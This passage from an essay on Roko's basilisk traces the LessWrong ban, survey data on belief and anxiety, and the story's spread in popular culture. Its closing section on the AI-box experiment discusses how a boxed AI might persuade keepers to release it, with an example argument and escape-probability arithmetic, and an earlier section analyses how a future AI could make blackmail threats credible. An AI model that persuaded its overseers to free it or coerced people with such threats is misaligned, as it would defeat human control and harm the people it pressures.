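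So Jiro was right that Yudkowsky had not ruled out every variant of Roko's argument, but that does not mean Yudkowsky accepted the basilisk in principle. Someone can think that no known version works, and that probably none ever will, without being able to prove it.

Jiro also tried to construct a version of the basilisk that would work. The usual reply is that an AI gains nothing by punishing people who ignore its threats. Jiro suggested that the AI might commit itself to punishing everyone who refused before it found out who had refused. It would then waste resources punishing those people, but gain from those who foresaw the commitment and gave in. Jiro compared this to terrorists whose ideology makes them carry out threats even when they gain nothing by it, which makes their threats more believable.

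For example, suppose the AI gains 19 units from each person who gives in and loses 1 unit for each person it punishes. If *f* is the fraction of people who give in, the commitment is worth 19*f* − (1 − *f*), or 20*f* − 1, units per person, so the AI gains from it whenever *f* is above 5%. If everyone refuses, the AI loses 1 unit per person and would have done better to make no threats. But if 10% give in, it gains 1 unit per person, and one more refusal makes almost no difference.

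The user bogus replied that an AI with so much to offer could reward its helpers instead, and that people would rather deal with an AI of that kind. bogus also argued that if people refuse to be blackmailed, nobody will build the blackmailer. wedrifid pointed out that one person's refusal does not guarantee this, because other people might build it anyway. After several exchanges, bogus remarked that probably nobody understood acausal trade.

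Jiro's version answers the objection that punishment is pointless, but not Yudkowsky's other objection, that nobody knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it. The commitment helps the AI only if people can foresee it, and nobody can inspect the commitments of an AI that does not exist. People might still give in because they imagine such a commitment, but then the AI has their help whether or not it ever makes one.

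RowanE, who had been explaining the basilisk to another user, expected the moderators to delete the discussion soon and told Jiro to think "long and hard" about whether anybody should try to save it. Jiro replied by quoting Yudkowsky.

### The end of the ban

Yudkowsky had written in the same thread that it was still there because he felt "too lethargic to delete it". He called r/xkcd's "Be nice" rule "a fine upstanding policy", though a moderator had just used it against him. The official policy was still that people should discuss the basilisk elsewhere, but in this case he would leave up anything r/xkcd would have allowed. He joked that future superintelligences will punish anyone who discusses the basilisk by condemning a simulated copy of them to "an eternity of forum posts" on the subject. RationalWiki's editors later put this joke near the top of their article.

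The ban was therefore already weakening in November 2014, though nobody had formally withdrawn it. TobyBartels thought the only thing missing might be a clear announcement that people could link to. Several others wanted an official page about the basilisk. One of them had considered writing it for LessWrong's wiki but feared that users who disagreed about the ban would keep deleting and restoring the text. This user thought it would be safer for someone of high standing who had supported the ban to write it, preferably Yudkowsky.

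Within days, Yudkowsky seems to have agreed to write a page about Roko's basilisk. In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, a LessWrong post from the same month, XiXiDu wrote that the long quarrel, including the row over the comic, was damaging his health and that he wanted to end it. He offered to put a statement endorsed by MIRI at the top of any of his blog posts. A reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, gave him two ways to make peace. He could add a statement of regret to all his posts, or he could delete his site and stop writing about MIRI and Yudkowsky. If he did neither, according to the reply, Yudkowsky would feel free to criticise him, and was "probably going to put up a page about Roko's Basilisk soon".

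One commenter compared the proposed statement to a Stalinist self-criticism. XiXiDu nevertheless deleted many of his posts and put a version of the statement on his site. Yudkowsky accepted this as a possible sign of good faith.

LessWrong's official wiki page on the basilisk took more than ten months to appear. The site published it and lifted the ban in October 2015. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, announced both changes on 5 October. He wrote that moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions, and that he hoped people would now have to rely less on guesswork.

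The comic probably helped lead to the page, though there is no direct evidence that it did. It prompted several people to ask for one, and Yudkowsky apparently promised one within days. But Bensinger did not give the comic as a reason, and he wrote much more about errors by Slate and RationalWiki, both of which had covered the basilisk before the comic appeared.

One of the three misconceptions Bensinger wanted to correct was that LessWrong's users believed Roko's argument. Anyone with a few points from other users could post on the site, so Roko's post did not show that anyone else agreed with him. Slate's David Auerbach had described the users as "freaked out" by the basilisk without establishing how many of them, if any, believed in it. Bensinger put much of the blame for this misconception on the ban.

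Another misconception was that Roko had been trying to raise money for the AI he opposed. Bensinger attributed this to a logical mistake, since the claim that an AI would punish people who had not given enough can equally be a reason to donate or a reason not to build the AI. RationalWiki's editors had called the basilisk "an argument used" to get people to donate, but they gave no example of anyone doing so, and other sites then repeated the claim. Bensinger thought the error serious because trying to extort money with a bad argument is much worse than running a blog where someone once posted one.

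He also objected to the impression that only eccentrics on the internet care about problems like Newcomb's. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about them, and a journalist who makes fun of the basilisk can leave people thinking the whole subject is a joke.

Bensinger also criticized Yudkowsky. He argued that if Yudkowsky had thought somebody might repair Roko's argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public. If he had not thought so, or had soon stopped thinking so, a ban lasting years was a poor way to teach people to be careful with information hazards. The new wiki page similarly advised anyone with dangerous information to be wary of visibly suppressing it, because this attracts attention to it.

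Under Bensinger's post, one reader objected that he had left out part of the story: hardly anyone had accepted Roko's exact argument, but many users had found something like it plausible, and Yudkowsky had been convinced enough of its plausibility to ban the subject. ChristianKl replied that a good programmer guards against security holes even when he can't find any. anon85 answered that keeping code secret makes holes more likely to remain. The programming comparison supports a short delay while a few experts look for problems, but it is hard to see how it supports five years of deleting other people's refutations.

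## The spread of the story and public views of the two ideas, 2014 to 2026

### How much the comic spread the story

The title text names Roko's basilisk without explaining it, so readers who wanted to understand the joke had to look the name up. LessWrong users noticed this at once. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one commenter told Munroe that the first rule of basilisks is not to make thousands of people google them. Another searched for the basilisk together with LessWrong's name and found RationalWiki's article first and nothing by Yudkowsky on the first page. A search for "AI box" returned Yudkowsky's website on the first page, but below Wikipedia and RationalWiki.

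The comic therefore very probably sent readers to RationalWiki, though it is much harder to say how many. The story was already spreading before the comic appeared. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the name was trending on Google by late 2012, two years earlier. Slate's article had reached a general audience four months before the comic.

A LessWrong user asked in the thread whether the site's traffic had jumped. Rice later published daily visit counts from February 2009 to January 2017 in *LessWrong analytics post*. These figures cover the whole site, so they can't distinguish visitors looking for the basilisk from those interested in AI boxing or those who had followed an unrelated link. They also end 16 months before Elon Musk's basilisk joke of May 2018, so they can't be used to compare the joke's effect on traffic with the comic's.

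The figures are more useful for the beginning of the story, where they show that the basilisk did not become famous through a rush of visitors in July 2010. LessWrong had 3,351 visits on the day Roko published his post and 3,016 the next day, close to the 3,422 and 2,695 on the same two days a week earlier. A popular link could increase traffic far more. On 26 September 2010, visits rose from under 4,000 to almost 37,000 in a day.

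*LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* lists the site's 20 most viewed posts up to then. The thread about the comic is not among them, so it had fewer views than the twentieth post, which had roughly 95,000. Many people may still have looked up the basilisk, since most who did would have landed on RationalWiki instead.

The best evidence of how much the comic spread the story comes from a long 2016 survey of users of LessWrong and of the blogs and forums many of them had moved to. The survey, which 3,083 people answered, had a section on the basilisk that included a question about where people had read Roko's argument.

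| Where they read it | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's post on LessWrong | 323 | 20.2% |
| RationalWiki | 314 | 19.6% |
| LessWrong's wiki | 234 | 14.6% |
| Word of mouth | 222 | 13.9% |
| Somewhere else | 194 | 12.1% |
| Reddit | 171 | 10.7% |
| A news article | 71 | 4.4% |
| xkcd | 61 | 3.8% |

The comic comes last, just behind all news articles combined, including Slate's. But the question probably understates the comic's effect. The title text does not contain Roko's argument, so someone who saw the comic, searched for the name and read RationalWiki's article could reasonably have answered "RationalWiki". The respondents also had some connection to LessWrong, which gave them many other chances to hear the story. The comic's share may have been much larger among xkcd's other readers, but the survey did not reach them.

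The comic has only a small place in later histories of the story. The timeline in Know Your Meme's *Roko's basilisk* goes from Slate to Yudkowsky's comments on r/Futurology and then to LessWrong's wiki page of October 2015, without mentioning xkcd. RationalWiki's editors list the comic first among the basilisk's appearances in popular culture.

Munroe brought the basilisk's name to a large new audience, but the name was already well known online, and these figures do not separate his effect from Slate's. The claim that the comic made the basilisk famous therefore looks too strong.

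### Belief and worry

The same survey is the only count of how many people believed or feared the argument. Of those who answered, 1,055 (71.8%) thought Roko's argument was incorrect. Another 339 (23.1%) thought it was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 75 (5.1%) simply thought it was correct.

The organiser had expected the last figure to be lower and suspected that some of the answers were not serious. A few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, and he wished he had asked whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, to see how many said yes. Eight of the 75 had said that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. Only about half of the 75 thought that ideas like it were dangerous because of decision theory, which is the danger Roko described.

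When the survey asked whether people had ever felt anxious about the basilisk, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes these figures, rightly warning that the respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong's users in general. It takes the figures as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern", but a question about whether people had *ever* felt anxious can't show that the concern was ongoing. The survey also asked who was worried at the time, and 29 people (1.8%) said they were, while another 60 (3.7%) said they worried about everything.

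Most of the worry was brief. The survey asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about the basilisk, and 804 of them gave a length of time. Of these, 711 gave an hour or less, 80 gave between a day and a week, and 13 gave a month or more, including four who said "years". Only 331 people had said they had ever felt anxious, so many of the 804 must have counted a moment's unease or time spent thinking about the argument.

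Thirteen people are a very small share of the survey's respondents, but a month of fear is serious for anyone who has it. These answers fit what RationalWiki's editors reported about the distressed readers who wrote to them, but not the picture of a whole forum in terror. The survey may have missed some of the worst cases, since someone badly frightened in 2010 might have been avoiding LessWrong by 2016.

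The survey also tested the remark in Slate that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Respondents with autism were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the difference was much larger for those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One would expect this if the basilisk mainly troubled people already prone to intrusive worries.

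In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler focuses more on the form people's fear took than on how many were afraid. She treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who would not call them religious. She considers how the argument draws on older religious arguments, how the community reacted, and how people came to expect the "Singularity", here meaning the superintelligent AI itself, to be a being with its own aims. The case interests her because LessWrong's users wanted to perfect human reason and thought of religion as its opposite.

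Her sources include Roko's post, Slate's article, Reddit threads from 2015 in which people tried to refute the basilisk, and Yudkowsky's comments, one of which he posted in the LessWrong thread about xkcd on the day the comic appeared. The quarrel over Munroe's joke thus became evidence in an academic study of the basilisk. This is a smaller influence than bringing in readers, but it is easier to document.

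The religious parallel is a good one because Roko's AI judges the dead and spares people who never heard of it, and Christians have long argued about whether people who never heard the gospel can be damned. RationalWiki suggests reading "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said that both fail because there are many possible gods.

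But an argument can have a religious form without anyone holding it as a religion. Roko described this judge to argue that nobody should build it, and most of the survey's respondents rejected his reasoning. Posts and comments can show how people who feared the AI thought about it, but not how common such thinking was. The survey is a better guide to that, despite its faults.

### From Grimes to Ziz LaSota

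The basilisk's best-known appearance after the comic began with a pun by the Canadian musician Grimes. Her October 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" has a character called Rococo Basilisk, after the ornate eighteenth-century style. Grimes said the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but also a little like Marie Antoinette. Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, found that Grimes had already used it, and wrote to her. On 7 May that year the gossip site Page Six reported that they were a couple, and Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk".

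This brought the basilisk to people who followed celebrities and had no interest in decision theory. In April the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* had broadcast an episode in which the programmer Gilfoyle explains the basilisk, so a sharp rise in searches around May would not all be due to Musk and Grimes. In November Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", whose video had more than 400,000 views within two days. The song's publicity promised that future AI rulers would think better of anyone who listened, which is a very easy demand to meet, like the one in Munroe's title text.

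As the story spread, retellings tended to leave out Roko's reason for telling it. Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI so that the basilisk will not punish him later, which is the opposite of what Roko concluded. The Conversation, explaining the Musk and Grimes joke in 2018, presented Roko's question as a choice between helping to build an AI that would make people obsolete and risking eternal punishment. In Know Your Meme's account, Roko imagined an AI that would destroy people who had not supported it. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk*, from March 2025, quotes his passage about donors at length and then covers his regret at having learned of such ideas. None of these three accounts mentions that he wanted to change the AI's design so that it could not make such threats.

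They also avoid the worst form of the error, the claim that Roko was asking for money, which Rob Bensinger had tried to correct in 2015. But a reader who learns about the threat but not Roko's conclusion will naturally take the argument as a reason to help the AI. The opening of RationalWiki's article has the same effect.

Critics had alleged that the story raised money for MIRI, and the 2016 survey has some evidence on this. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated, as were people who had worried about it at some point. But those who called it correct had given about $6,600 in all, roughly 5% of the total, and they were also about 5% of the people who answered the question. The organiser suspected that people who can worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general and donate for that reason. This seems likely, though the survey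 could not test it. He also warned that one person lying about a large donation could spoil the figures.

The fear was serious and lasting for at least one person. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a small group known as the Zizians, and quoted her blog. LaSota had written that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

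LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish her for trying to stop them, which is almost the reverse of Roko's threat. Refuting Roko's version, or explaining that a friendly AI would never torture anyone, would not have answered her fear. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it applies to both, as does his advice to ignore such threats.

The *Times* also quoted Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that grew out of the same community. She thought that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone is already part of the way to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Salamon is inside the movement, and her view is close to Singler's. LaSota's case shows that the basilisk can become part of a person's deepest commitments, but not that this happens often.

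Most of the other attention in 2025 was much lighter. "Plaything", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, refers to the basilisk. In September people on X discovered that the head of wearable devices at EssilorLuxottica, which makes smart glasses with Meta, was called Rocco Basilico. One post that had him introduce himself as Roko's basilisk, maker of an AI "that you put on your body", got more than 10,000 likes in a day without explaining the joke.

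### The AI box and the power to persuade

Some LessWrong users regretted that Munroe had put the AI box and the basilisk in the same comic. One complained in 2014 that many people would first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside a far more speculative idea that Munroe, in the title text, told them to mock. The basilisk did get most of the attention, though all eight panels are about the AI box.

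Cueball claims that a superintelligent AI "can convince anyone of anything". In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user suggested that a boxed AI should tell its keeper that somebody else was building an AI without a box, and that the boxed AI was the keeper's only defence. RowanE replied that a superintelligence could think of better arguments than any human can. People who decide that they would resist the best argument they can think of have therefore learned little about whether they could keep a superintelligence in its box.

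Cueball's claim that an AI could convince anyone of anything is also much stronger than the case against boxing requires. A boxed AI only has to convince one person who can open the box to do so. If it has a 1% chance of persuading a keeper in any one conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it is still inside after *n* conversations is 0.99 to the power *n*. After 100 conversations, it has a 63% chance of being out, even though a keeper who refuses 99 times in 100 would look very reliable in a two-hour test.

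One possible precaution is to require two keepers to agree. By the same calculation, if the AI has to persuade each of them separately, its chance of success falls to one in 10,000 per attempt and about 1% over 100 attempts. Real conversations would not be independent, since the AI could learn from its failures and one keeper might persuade the other. But the number of people an AI talks to and the number who have to give way both make a large difference, and the 2002 games, with one keeper and one conversation each, could not measure either effect.

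Munroe returned to the subject in June 2022 with xkcd 2635. Explain xkcd's *Superintelligent AIs* describes Cueball and his friend Megan standing beneath three glowing, floating AIs that talk over one another. One explains what Turing really meant by his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Another invents a three-track version of the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about whom a runaway trolley should hit. The third begins, "But suppose the AI in the box told the human that..." The caption says this should have surprised nobody, because AI researchers had made the AIs.

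The joke in the 2014 comic is that a dangerous AI wants to be in its box. In the 2022 comic, nobody has boxed the AIs, and the one discussing the box doesn't seem to notice that the question might apply to it. Munroe is now making fun of researchers who enjoy the puzzle so much that they have passed the habit of discussing it on to their machines. His title text reverses a line from *Jurassic Park*, accusing scientists of being so busy asking whether they should that they never asked whether they could.

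Munroe also explains less in the later comic. In the earlier one, Cueball had to tell Black Hat, and the reader, what the AI-box experiment was. The later one explains it in half a sentence and treats it the same way as the Turing test and the trolley problem, which are far better known. Munroe seems to have expected his readers to recognise it by then, though xkcd's readers are hardly typical of the public. The basilisk does not appear in the later comic.
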